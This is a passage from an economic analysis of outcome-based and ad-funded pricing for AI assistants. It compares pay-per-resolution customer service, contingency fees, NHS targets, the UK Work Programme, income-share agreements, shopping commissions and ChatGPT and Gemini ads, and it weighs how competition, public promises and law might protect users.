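The problem is much like designing a statistical test to tell the two models apart. If R is the sum of the test's two error rates, the largest payment the buyer must be ready to make is the difference in the models' costs divided by (1 − R). In the first example, a test that attributes every pass to the better model and every failure to the cheaper one is wrong 40% of the time for each model. R is therefore 0.8, and the payment is again 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 cents. Saig and colleagues prove that this correspondence between payments and tests holds for any number of models and scores, even if the buyer knows only an upper limit on the difference in cost.

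They tested such contracts on results from three sizes of Llama 2 and its coding version. For programming tasks, not knowing the seller's exact costs raised the payment by about 15%. The easier set of tasks needed higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together. For conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a standard amount for most others and a bonus for the highest. Not knowing the costs raised that maximum by only 1.7%. A contract designed to minimise the average payment cost 15% more.

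These models are old, and the buyer has to know how often each one earns each score. The method also needs a good scorer. A seller could train its model specifically to score well, and a scorer that reads only the text can't verify whether a refund arrived.

The definition of a resolution can also change which model the seller uses. Suppose a better model costs the seller 10 cents more per conversation and raises the share of problems it really solves from 50% to 70%. If the seller could bill only for solved problems, the better model would bring in another 19.8 cents per conversation at Fin's price, so the seller would use it. But if silent customers also count as resolved, the billable share might rise only from 70% to 76%. The better model would then bring in just 5.9 cents more, so the seller would choose the cheaper one.

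### Do resolved problems stay resolved?

The sellers' success rates are their own claims, and they don't all measure the same thing. Fin says it resolves 76% of queries on average without a human. In a guide to its internal measures, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover to a human, and separately tracks those the customer confirmed. If its 70% rate uses that definition, it includes interactions where the customer gave up.

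Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers. One of the researchers works at Alibaba. Some workers supervised an AI agent that dealt with standard questions, while the others answered everything themselves.

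After 43% of chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Humans handled the vast majority of these chats, so this wasn't a failure of AI. But it means a customer's silence for a few hours or days is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

On standard questions, the AI agent made chats about 17% shorter and had no significant effect on repeat contacts, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The agent finished 3,874 chats without a human taking over, the ones a seller would most likely bill for. Compared with similar chats handled by humans, these were 65% shorter and led to about as many repeat contacts, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think customers probably disliked how the agent communicated. Today's agents may well do better, but a seller paid per resolution has little reason to care about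 such a gap in ratings.

Customers did worst when the system passed them to a human only after noticing that they were frustrated. The repeat-contact rate was 6 percentage points higher than in similar chats handled by humans throughout, and the workers who took over made less effort than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could not be saved. Pay may also have contributed, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Workers' pay for standard chats depended only on how many they handled. For other chats, pay also rose with quality, and ratings for those chats went up slightly.

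Zendesk has a language model check each conversation, which should catch some false resolutions but may miss many. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to estimate customers' satisfaction in 70,450 of an online fundraising company's support conversations on Intercom. Customers had rated 3,911 of these conversations, giving 355 of them 3 or lower out of 5. The model identified only 31% of those unhappy customers, and when it flagged someone as unhappy, it was right about half the time.

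One customer wrote politely about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating. A model that reads only the conversation will have trouble detecting dissatisfaction in customers like this. Potteiger's firm sells this kind of analysis, so it had little to gain from finding that the model missed so many. But Zendesk uses a different model, which checks whether the request was resolved, not whether the customer was satisfied, so its error rate could be much lower or higher. Neither study measured how many billed resolutions were false.

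### Making false resolutions less profitable

The cheapest remedy is to give customers longer to reopen an issue and to count more ways of doing so. Fin's rule has no time limit, but it applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation. A contract could cancel the charge if the same customer contacts the business about the same issue within seven days, whether by chat, email or phone. Alibaba already measures repeat contacts over seven days. Some customers would return for reasons that weren't the agent's fault, but the seller could allow for this in its price.

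Refunds alone are a weak deterrent to false resolutions. If the business catches one in four and the seller only gives back the fee, the seller still keeps three-quarters of the money from them. False resolutions would earn the seller nothing on average only if it paid back four times the fee, or $3.96, for each one caught.

Audits are getting easier. Since May, Zendesk (2026) has shown businesses which tickets it counted, and Fin's customers can look up each conversation behind a charge. Salesforce says that in a dispute it can supply full transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly, but that wouldn't help a business that objects to the rules themselves. Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, which advises companies on software contracts, recommends putting clear definitions in the order form, along with terms for checking bills and settling disputes. He also recommends terms that compensate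 the buyer if the reported resolution rate doesn't match the buyer's experience.

Customers are the best judges of whether they got help, but charging only when they confirm it has drawbacks. Customers rated only 17% of the chats in the Alibaba experiment and under 6% of the conversations Potteiger studied. If only 17% of satisfied customers confirmed, a seller would have to charge about six times as much per resolution to earn the same, and its agent would probably pester people to confirm. The customer who is owed $40 also can't know at the end of the chat whether the money will come.

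Asking a random sample of customers a week or two later would be better. If 200 replied and 20% said their problem remained unsolved, the true figure would probably be between about 14% and 26%. A shop that had paid for 10,000 resolutions could then claim back 20% of the bill, or $1,980. People who reply may differ from those who don't, so the shop might need to offer a small reward for answering.

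All these checks depend on the business wanting its customers' problems solved. A shop that profits when people give up on refunds has little reason to ask them later whether they were satisfied, and an audit of averted cancellations would confirm that the customers stayed. The contract could pay the seller the same fee whether a customer cancels or stays, so the seller would gain nothing by talking people out of leaving.

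## Could individuals pay for lasting results?

In customer service, the business that pays for a result isn't the person who needs it. If people paid an assistant themselves, for a new job or a lower bill, the buyer would also be the person who is supposed to benefit. Such a deal has to pass four tests:

- Measurement: both sides can observe the result and agree on whether it has happened.
- Credit: the result came from the assistant's help, and the person wouldn't have managed it anyway.
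- Timing: the result arrives soon enough for the seller to bill for it.
- Selection: the seller can't profit by choosing people who need little help and neglecting the rest.

Lawyers, doctors, employment contractors and schools have all worked under terms like these, and each has had trouble with at least one of the tests.

### Lawyers who earn nothing if they lose

In US injury cases, lawyers commonly charge a share of what they win, often about a third, and nothing if they lose. This arrangement passes the first three tests fairly well because both sides can count the money, the lawyer's work usually contributes a lot to winning it, and the client pays the fee out of the settlement.

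A lawyer and client can still disagree about how hard to fight. Suppose an insurer offers $30,000, and another 60 hours of work would raise the offer to $42,000. Of the extra $12,000, the client would get $8,000 and the lawyer $4,000, or about $67 for each additional hour. The lawyer will prefer to settle now if other cases pay better than that.

Selection is a bigger problem. Lawyers who are paid only if they win turn away weak cases and strong cases that are too small. A third of a $600 insurance claim is $200, which would cover very little of a lawyer's time, so people with small claims mostly have to manage without one.

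### Doctors with targets

Health is harder to measure than money, so schemes that pay doctors by results mostly reward steps that ought to lead to better health. In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service began tying 20–25% of family doctors' practice income to more than 150 quality indicators. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme.

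One year after a payment began, recorded performance was typically 6.1 percentage points above what the earlier trend predicted. After three years the gain was 0.7 points. Checks that usually needed their own appointment, such as eye screening for people with diabetes, improved most, by 24 points in the first year. Measures closer to health, such as blood pressure control, gained 2.6 points at first but were slightly below the trend by the third year. Many indicators were already improving before 2004 and some were near their maximum, so the three-year figures may understate the effect.

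When the health service stopped paying for some indicators, recorded performance on them fell by about 11 points within a year. Part of the rise and fall was probably just a change in record-keeping. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and were often right at the target. After three years, performance on nineteen indicators that never carried a payment was 1.9 points below trend, as we would expect from the measured-task problem.

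Deaths from the targeted conditions didn't fall faster than in comparable countries. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, but other policies may have contributed. A company that charged for each blood pressure reading its assistant brought under the target could likewise get more good readings without anyone knowing how much healthier its users were.

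Researchers can rarely tell from real clinics what the best treatment would have been. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) avoided this problem in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* by running a laboratory experiment. They asked 42 medical students to act as doctors and choose how many services, from zero to ten, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. A screen showed the student's profit and the patient's benefit for every choice. The researchers paid 20 students for each service and the other 22 a fixed sum per patient. They gave the money value of the patients' benefit to a charity that treats eye disease, so poor choices meant less money for treating real patients.

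| Patient's health | Best number of services | Average when paid per service | Average when paid per patient | Benefit lost, per service | Benefit lost, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Bad | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Students who were paid per service provided an average of 6.6 services, and those paid per patient provided 4.4, compared with a best average of 5. Payment per service, which resembles metered pricing, led to over-treatment, mostly of healthier patients. Payment per patient, which resembles a flat subscription, led to under-treatment, mostly of sicker patients. Only the difference in lost benefit for the healthiest group was statistically significant.

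The students responded to very small sums. With a fixed payment, giving a sick patient five services instead of seven earned a student an extra 12 euro cents. But they also cared about the patients. Only 8% of their choices maximised profit, and six of the 42 students behaved as if only the patient's benefit mattered. In a related experiment, medical students were less profit-oriented than other students, so an AI company under pressure from investors might respond more strongly to financial incentives than the medical students did.

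Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues could have removed the conflict by paying students a share of the patient's benefit, because the screen showed that benefit as a number, but no doctor or AI company has such a number for a real person.

### Jobs that people might have found anyway

A job is much easier to observe than good health. From 2011 the UK government's Work Programme paid contractors to find work for the long-term unemployed. The government expected to refer 2.1 million people to the programme by March 2016, at a total cost of £2.8 billion. Until April 2014, contractors received a small fee for each person who joined. They received a larger payment once the person had worked for three or six months, then further payments every four weeks while the person stayed in work, for up to two years.

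The UK's Work Programme is one of the few large schemes that paid for lasting results. *Work Programme Costs* (2014), published by DWP, the government department in charge, puts spending up to March 2014 at £1.37 billion. Of this, £503 million was for people staying in work, more than the £332 million for getting them into work.

Even so, *The Work Programme* (2014), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that 27% of jobseekers aged 25 and over had moved into work lasting at least six months, about the same as under earlier schemes. The government paid about 2% less.

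The programme had no control group, so nobody could say how many of these people would have found work without it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme*, a summary of a report by British MPs, cites the department's estimate that around 90% of benefit claimants move into a job within a year, usually before they would have joined the programme. Those who did join had worse prospects, but some of them would presumably have found work anyway. The auditors and the MPs asked the government to use control groups in future.

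The programme also struggled with selection. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) describes how contractors can exploit payment by results by concentrating on people who are likely to find work ("creaming") and neglecting those who aren't ("parking"). An example with invented numbers shows why both can be profitable.

Suppose a contractor earns £500 for each person who finds a job. Among people with good prospects, 80% would find one without help, and 82% would with £100 worth of coaching. Among people with poor prospects, the same coaching raises the share from 20% to 35%. Coaching someone with poor prospects therefore brings in an extra £75 on average, which is less than it costs. The contractor makes the most profit by signing up people with good prospects and coaching nobody, which brings in an average of £400 per person. Coaching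 people with poor prospects would add to profit only if the fee exceeded £667 (£100 ÷ 0.15).

The government tried to solve this by dividing people into nine groups, mainly by the type of benefit they received, and paying contractors more for those that were harder to help. It also assigned people to contractors at random, so contractors couldn't turn anyone away. But they could still choose whom to help, and prospects varied a great deal within each group. Carter and Whitworth quote one provider describing a traffic-light system in which "green" clients had appointments once or twice a week, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The National Audit Office found that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each person in the harder groups than they had planned when they bid for the work. In one of those groups, people claiming a sickness-related benefit, 11% got lasting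 jobs, compared with 12% under earlier schemes and a target of 22%.

An AI company would be much better at creaming than these contractors are. Someone who has discussed their work history, health and confidence with an assistant for a year has told it far more about their job prospects than they could on any benefits form. The company could use this information to charge fairly for harder cases, or to offer its success fee only to people who were about to find a job anyway.

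### A school with a claim on its students' pay

The government was the buyer in the Work Programme, but students buy for themselves under an income-share agreement. They pay a school little or nothing at first and promise it a share of their later earnings. BloomTech, a US coding school founded in 2017 as Lambda School, funded nearly all its students this way. Students owed 17% of their income if they got a job in a related field that paid more than $50,000, according to *CFPB fines vocational school for deceiving students hiding finance charges* (2024). A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month, while one earning $49,000 would pay nothing.

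In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred, had deceived students. They had said the agreements weren't loans, when in fact they were, with an average finance charge of about $4,000. They had also advertised that as many as 86% of graduates found jobs, while the school's internal figures were closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%, according to CFPB (2024). Allred had publicised a 100% placement rate for a class of one student, according to Law360's *CFPB's Expanding Scope Evident In Coding Bootcamp Fine* (2024).

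The regulator permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It also imposed $164,000 in penalties and ordered the school to stop collecting from some graduates and to let current students withdraw without penalty.

BloomTech had sold its agreements with the argument that makes payment by results attractive for AI. It told students that its interests matched theirs because it got paid only when they found a well-paid job. CFPB's *BloomTech Inc and Austen Allred* lists this among the school's false claims. The timing test helps explain how such a claim can be false. A school has to pay its teachers long before its graduates earn anything, so it has a reason to sell the agreements to investors for cash. After the sale, it has its money whether or not the students find work.

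Success fees also don't protect buyers from every loss. A student who never got a qualifying job owed no share of their pay, but had still spent months on a course they chose partly because of a false placement rate.

### Success fees for an assistant

Of the things an assistant could do for an individual, recovering money comes closest to passing the four tests. Firms that negotiate phone and internet bills often charge a share of what they save the customer, and some claims firms charge a share of the customer's compensation.

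Suppose an AI agent persuades an internet provider to cut a bill from $80 a month to $60, and charges 40% of the first year's savings. The user saves $240 and pays $96 of it to the agent's owner. The two bills show how much the user saved, but the provider might have given the same discount to anyone who asked. The agent might also have accepted a slower connection or a two-year contract to get the lower price. A good contract would charge only for savings on the same service with the same freedom to leave.

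A company that handles claims has more reason to seek a larger settlement if its fee is a share of the money rather than a flat sum. In the earlier insurance example, the company earned $5 for a settled dispute, so it would gain nothing by pushing a $200 offer up to $600. If it took 25% of the settlement, the better offer would earn it another $100.

AI could also help people whose cases are too small for a lawyer. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of winning a $600 claim and the seller takes 25%, the seller earns $30 on average. At 2 cents a session, a hundred sessions would cost $2. A seller with such low costs has much less reason to turn down hard cases. It also has little reason to turn down hopeless ones, so insurers might receive many weak claims and pass on the cost of handling them.

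### Why a commission rewards any purchase

A commission also pays for results, but the result is a sale. OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, which let US users buy products inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases, while the service would be free for users and wouldn't affect prices.

The problem is easiest to see by comparing what the two sides stand to gain from a recommendation:

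expected commission = commission rate × price × chance that the user buys

user's expected gain = (value to the user − price) × chance that the user buys

The product's value to the user appears only in the second formula. That value still affects the commission indirectly, because people are more likely to buy things they expect to like. But a higher price reduces the user's gain and raises the commission on each sale.

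If the person who can't sleep buys a mattress through an AI company that takes a 5% commission, the company earns $15 on a $300 mattress and $60 on a $1,200 one. If the cheaper one would suit the user just as well, buying the more expensive one means the user spends an extra $900 and the company earns an extra $45. The company earns nothing from advising the user to stop drinking coffee in the evening, even if that would solve the problem.

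Charging all merchants the same commission rate would remove the company's reason to favour one shop over another, but it would still earn more if the user bought something. Cancelling the commission when a user returns the product would help somewhat, though many people keep things they regret buying.

Commissions are also harder to separate from the answer than ads are. ChatGPT's ads appear in a box below the reply, whereas Instant Checkout's fees came from products that ChatGPT had recommended. OpenAI said it ranked products purely by relevance and didn't favor those with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI did consider whether each one offered Instant Checkout when ranking them. OpenAI said this was for the user's experience, and a quicker checkout is convenient, but it also meant that a shop that had agreed to pay OpenAI could appear above one that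 hadn't.

The experiment was short-lived. OpenAI had said at launch that more than a million merchants on the shopping platform Shopify would join soon. In March 2026, Shopify's president said that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's customers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website. Also in March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the first version hadn't been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts.

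OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its "dots" agents buy things for US Pro subscribers. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users review the items and total, then approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI takes no cut for now, though *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (Anews, 2026) notes that the feature could eventually bring in revenue.

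Without a commission, OpenAI has no direct stake in what a Wallet user buys. If it started taking one, users would still have some protection because they can refuse to approve a purchase. But OpenAI expects people to eventually let the agent buy things without asking for approval, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. If OpenAI also earned a commission, it would profit from an agent that bought a little too readily, and the user might never look closely at any single purchase.

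### OpenAI's plans to share in results

OpenAI has said it wants to be paid for results as well as for use. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote in January that new kinds of pricing, including licensing and outcome-based pricing, "will share in the value created". She linked them to scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling. She also described people using ChatGPT to understand health symptoms, manage budgets and think clearly when stressed, but proposed no outcome-based price for any of these uses.

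Friar also wrote that what developers and businesses spend on access to OpenAI's models grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". That overstates how closely metered pricing is tied to outcomes, since customers also pay for the tokens used in failed attempts.

OpenAI's plans are still vague. Efrati's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers’ AI-Aided Discoveries* reported on them for the technology news site The Information. Hospitality Today's summary, *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers’ AI-aided discoveries*, describes the idea as one for businesses and says OpenAI hadn't decided how to work out how much of a result was due to its AI. It also says the company could one day seek a share of hotel bookings, which would be another commission on purchases.

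In August, *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* (The Next Web) relayed another report that some of OpenAI's largest customers now pay only for completed jobs, such as a customer-service conversation handled from start to finish. OpenAI hasn't announced this, and the prices and terms are unknown.

It makes sense to start pay-for-results pricing with businesses. A drug company keeps records of its trials and sales, and has lawyers who can argue over what OpenAI contributed. Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Works, Report Says* notes that, even with businesses, Sierra has said outcome-based pricing becomes difficult when a result can't be cleanly attributed to the software. The problem is greater for individuals, because very little in a person's private life can be cleanly attributed to software.

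### Which results could an individual pay for?

The table applies the four tests to things people might want from an assistant.

| Result | Measurement | Credit | Timing | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money recovered or a lower bill | Easy | Usually clear | Weeks or months | Mild problem, because attempts are cheap |
| A passed exam | Easy | Many would pass anyway | Months | Seller gains from strong students |
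| A lasting job | Fairly easy | Unclear for any one person | Six months or more | Seller gains from people with good prospects |
| Higher savings | Possible if the seller sees every account and debt | Mixed up with pay rises and luck | A year or more | Seller gains from high earners |
| Better sleep or less pain | Mostly the user's own account | Many improve anyway | Weeks, but problems return | Seller gains from mild cases |
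| Friendship, confidence or good judgement | No agreed measure | Very unclear | Years | Hard to detect |

Only the first row looks ready for ordinary success fees. Paying for results might also work for skills and jobs if the seller charged for its average effect on a group instead of for each person's result. Suppose a company lets a random half of its applicants use a job-hunting assistant now and asks the rest to wait six months. If 66% of the users and 60% of those waiting have found work by then, the assistant produced about six extra jobs per 100 users. If users agree that an extra job is worth $5,000, the company could charge each user $300.

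Charging this way would pass the credit test. It would also reduce creaming, because people who would have found work anyway add nothing to the measured effect and so lower the fee. But the comparison would need about 1,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and one half would have to wait for the service. The fee would also be based on the average effect, so a person who found no job would still owe $300.

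Savings are easy to measure but a poor basis for a fee, because a user could raise their balance by running up a credit card, skipping the dentist or working so much that they never see their children. For health, friendship and judgement, any number simple enough to put on a bill would leave out much of what matters. For example, an assistant that charged for each new friend would encourage users to count acquaintances as friends.

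### What the seller would have to know

Measuring results also intrudes on users' privacy. The Work Programme paid for only one kind of result, but the government still needed much more than contractors' own claims to check it. It used tax records to estimate how many jobs contractors had failed to report, and it dropped a requirement to get permission before contacting employers. Even so, according to the National Audit Office, by March 2014 it had paid an estimated £11 million for people staying in jobs that it couldn't confirm.

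An AI company that charged users when their savings grew would want to see their bank accounts and debts. One that charged for better health might want medical records or data from a watch, starting before the user signed up and continuing for years. It couldn't rely on users' own reports, because users who owe money when they succeed have a reason to say they haven't. The more a company's revenue depends on results, the stronger its case for checking up on its customers. If it also sells ads, the same information helps it target the ads.

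Users would also find it hard to withdraw. The seller couldn't tell whether someone who cut off access to their bank account wanted privacy or was avoiding the fee, so it would probably charge for leaving early. That would keep people in an arrangement they no longer wanted.

A contract can limit this when the result is simple. An exam board could confirm a pass, or an employer could confirm that someone still works there, without the seller seeing anything else. An independent firm could do the checking and delete the evidence once the user had paid. Charging for the average effect needs even less data, because the company could follow a random sample. With 400 people, it could estimate the share in work to within about five percentage points without tracking anyone else. However, people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

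The least intrusive way to measure sleep, loneliness or confidence is to ask people how they are doing and let them decline to answer. Their answers would be too easy to distort to base a bill on, but they would still be useful for improving the product. People will probably also answer more honestly if their answers don't affect what they pay.

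## Can competition, promises or law protect users?

Every way of charging leaves a company some reason to act against its users' interests. Rivals could win over the users it treats badly, its own public promises could limit what it does, and governments could make harmful designs illegal or unprofitable.

### How rivals could reduce ads

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, each time a non-subscriber asks a question, whether to put an ad in the answer. An ad earns money immediately. An answer without one makes the user more likely to come back and eventually subscribe. The company compares the two:

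advantage of showing the ad = R × P + β × (later profit after an ad − later profit after an ad-free answer)

Here R is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer instead of going elsewhere, P is the chance that they do, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to the future.

Suppose a mattress ad would earn 9 cents if the user reads the answer, there is an 80% chance of that, and leaving the ad out would raise later profits by 6 cents. If β is 0.95, the ad brings in 7.2 cents on average now and costs 5.7 cents later, so the company shows it. It would leave out an ad worth 7 cents, which would bring in only 5.6 cents on average.

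In the model, a company that gives more weight to future revenue (a higher β) shows fewer ads. OpenAI's new main measure, "time-discounted revenue", is close to what the model's company maximises, so how many ads OpenAI shows may depend heavily on how much it discounts later revenue. A company that needs cash soon to pay for data centres will behave as if β were low.

Now suppose a rival improves, and the chance that the user reads the answer falls from 80% to 60%. The mattress ad then brings in only 5.4 cents, less than it will cost the company later, so the company drops it. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later didn't recover what it had lost.

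But only half of the result about competition follows from the model. Better rivals reduce what an ad earns now. Zhang and colleagues assume that they don't also reduce what the ad costs later. Better rivals could easily reduce that cost too, because a user who will probably leave anyway is worth less to the company. If the 6 cents fell to 5, the ad would cost 4.75 cents and the company would show it again. Strong competition might therefore lead a company to earn what it can from users before they leave.

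The model also assumes that ad-free answers build retention, so it doesn't test whether retention follows lasting welfare. In the insurance example, leaving the dispute unsettled could also make the user more likely to stay. Zhang and colleagues' main version assumes that seeing more ads makes people more willing to subscribe, presumably to escape the ads, but a variation in the appendix assumes the opposite. If the main version is right, a company could gain by making its free plan irritating.

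In another appendix, Zhang and colleagues add the user's benefit to what the company maximises. They prove that the most profitable choice is also the best one overall if it is profitable enough, and conclude that the two can differ only when the company is nearly indifferent. But "nearly indifferent" covers a wide range here. If β is 0.95 and the user's benefit is never more than a cent per answer or per period of subscription, the proof requires one choice to earn over 40 cents more than the other, while a commercial chat earns OpenAI about 5 cents by the earlier estimate. The most profitable choice may still be the best overall in practice, but the proof doesn't show it.

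### What rivals did about ads

Perplexity, an AI search company, behaved much as the model predicts. It began showing labelled ads below some answers in 2024 and phased them out late in 2025. Jacobs's *Perplexity walks away from ads to differentiate from OpenAI and Google* quotes an executive who explained that, with ads, "a user would just start doubting everything". The company had about $200 million in annualised revenue, largely from subscriptions, so it had a lot to lose if subscribers stopped trusting it. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine* suggests that the announcement, which came just after ChatGPT's ads began, was also partly marketing. Perplexity may reconsider ads.

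Google has moved in the other direction, toward ads in its Gemini app. In December 2025 it denied a report that it had told advertisers to expect them in 2026, and a spokesperson said it had "no current plans" for them, according to Android Central's *Amid rumors, Google assures Gemini users*. By April, its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea. Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reports that he said ad formats that worked in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could move to Gemini.

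This month the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Google DeepMind job advert that points to ads based on what users discuss with Gemini. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that past chats would also help to select the ads, and that AI searches earn Google less than traditional ones. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) likewise links the plan to slower growth in Google's ad business. Google has set no launch date, and the job advert doesn't show that it has decided to launch the ads.

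Google's public position softened after OpenAI started showing ads, which suggests that rivals can make ads easier to introduce as well as harder. The threat of users leaving ChatGPT over its ads will be weaker if Gemini has them too, and it didn't stop OpenAI even while Gemini and Claude had none. ChatGPT's ads had reached about 26% of responses by August, according to Asianet Newsable, and their run rate has tripled since then. OpenAI might have shown still more without rivals, so this doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues.

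Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, argue that competition won't help if all the competitors make money in the same way. If regulators split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, they say, three companies would be competing for attention instead of one. AI assistants differ more in how they make money. Anyone who dislikes ads can use Claude, and Anthropic made this the theme of its Super Bowl campaign. But people can choose between assistants only on differences they can see, and they can't see a slight bias in the answers.

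### What the promises commit the companies to

OpenAI promises to limit how it runs ads, while Anthropic promises not to run any. The table compares how easily outsiders could tell if each company broke its promise.

| Promise | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ads don't influence answers | Only with large audits, which could miss a change to every account | Show more ads beside the answers |
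| OpenAI: advertisers don't see conversations | Probably only after a leak or an official investigation | Use conversations itself to choose ads |
| OpenAI: it doesn't optimise for time spent | Only from internal records | Aim for more messages or daily users |
| Anthropic: no ads or unrequested product placements in Claude | Easily for visible ads, with difficulty for hidden influence | Earn more from longer answers, or take a commission on purchases users request |

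Anthropic's promise not to show ads is easier to check because one sponsored link would break it. It is also easier to keep, since Anthropic earns little from the kind of users whose access ads would fund. But the promise isn't permanent, because Anthropic says only that it will explain itself if it reconsiders.

A company can also loosen a promise openly. Google's privacy policy used to state without exception that Google didn't use the content of people's Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise ads. Since 16 October, the policy has included an exception for data that users make available to other Google services that support personalised ads. If someone lets Gemini read their email to get better answers, Google could then use some of that data for ads, depending on their settings. According to *Googles Datenschutzerklärung und Werbung*, a German analysis of the change, Google stresses that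 the connection is voluntary and still rules out ads based on sensitive categories such as health. But few people who connect their email to an assistant will be thinking about ads.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises in blog posts, which users would find hard to enforce in court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, so OpenAI would be taking a legal risk if it said ads didn't influence answers when they did. This protects users much less when a company announces a new policy before following it. Enforcement can also be slow. The FTC brought charges over Facebook's privacy changes in 2011, but Facebook didn't agree to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order until 2019.

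OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives a board some protection from shareholders if it gives up revenue for its users' sake, but the law doesn't require it to do so. Only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

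A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Either body could replace directors who broke a promise to users, but neither has the specific job of enforcing promises about ads.

The two companies' missions also don't determine what they should do about ads. OpenAI says it pursues advertising "always in support of" its mission, because ads make AI more accessible. Anthropic says wider access is central to its public benefit mission too, but that it wants to provide it without selling users' attention or data. It cites discounts for nonprofits and training for educators in over 60 countries, and may add cheaper plans and regional pricing.

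Either company could give itself more to lose by breaking its promise. For example, Anthropic could guarantee refunds in its subscription contracts if ads appear. OpenAI could pay an independent auditor to test its answers every year and agree in advance to publish the results. These steps would cost an honest company fairly little, so refusing to take them would be some reason to doubt the promise.

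### Hitzig's three proposals

In her essay reprinted by DT Next, Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its ad strategy, sets out three ways to avoid both ads that exploit people's fears and an assistant that only the rich can afford.

Her first proposal is that businesses pay a surcharge when they use AI at scale for valuable work that people used to do, such as writing property listings. The money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. US telecom carriers already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for low-income households, and many states add a similar charge to electricity bills.

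Anthropic's metered revenue this year has averaged about $35 billion, annualized. A 10% surcharge would raise $3.5 billion a year if customers didn't cut back, more than the $3 billion run rate that EconoTimes reported for ChatGPT's ads. But a company that added the surcharge alone would lose customers to its rivals, so the surcharge would probably require a law that covered all of them. If that law divided the money by number of free users, most of what Anthropic's customers paid in surcharges would go to ChatGPT.

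A subsidy would reduce OpenAI's need for ad revenue without making ads less profitable. OpenAI could take the subsidy and keep the ads, unless the subsidy were limited to ad-free plans. A subsidy would also not change the incentives around paid subscriptions.

The second proposal accepts ads but puts them under a board of independent experts and representatives of the people whose data is at stake. The board would have binding authority over which conversations a company could use to target ads, what counts as a major policy change, and what the company tells users. Such a board could have blocked or delayed OpenAI's decision in April to loosen its rule on ads near health topics, or at least made the company correct its launch post.

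Hitzig acknowledges that her precedents are only partial. Germany requires large companies to give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards, but shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on content moderation, but those rulings don't cover how Meta makes money.

It's also unclear how a billion users would choose their representatives. Facebook's last vote on its policies, in 2012, drew about 670,000 people. Nearly nine in ten opposed the changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of all users took part, so Facebook went ahead. Experts could represent users instead, though they might grow close to a company they deal with every week. And a board that controls only data and disclosure couldn't stop a company from considering ad revenue when it chooses between two models.

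Under the third proposal, a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. Hitzig's example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that keeps its members' health records encrypted. Researchers can use a member's records only if that member agrees to the specific request. Members also govern the cooperative's policies and elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests.

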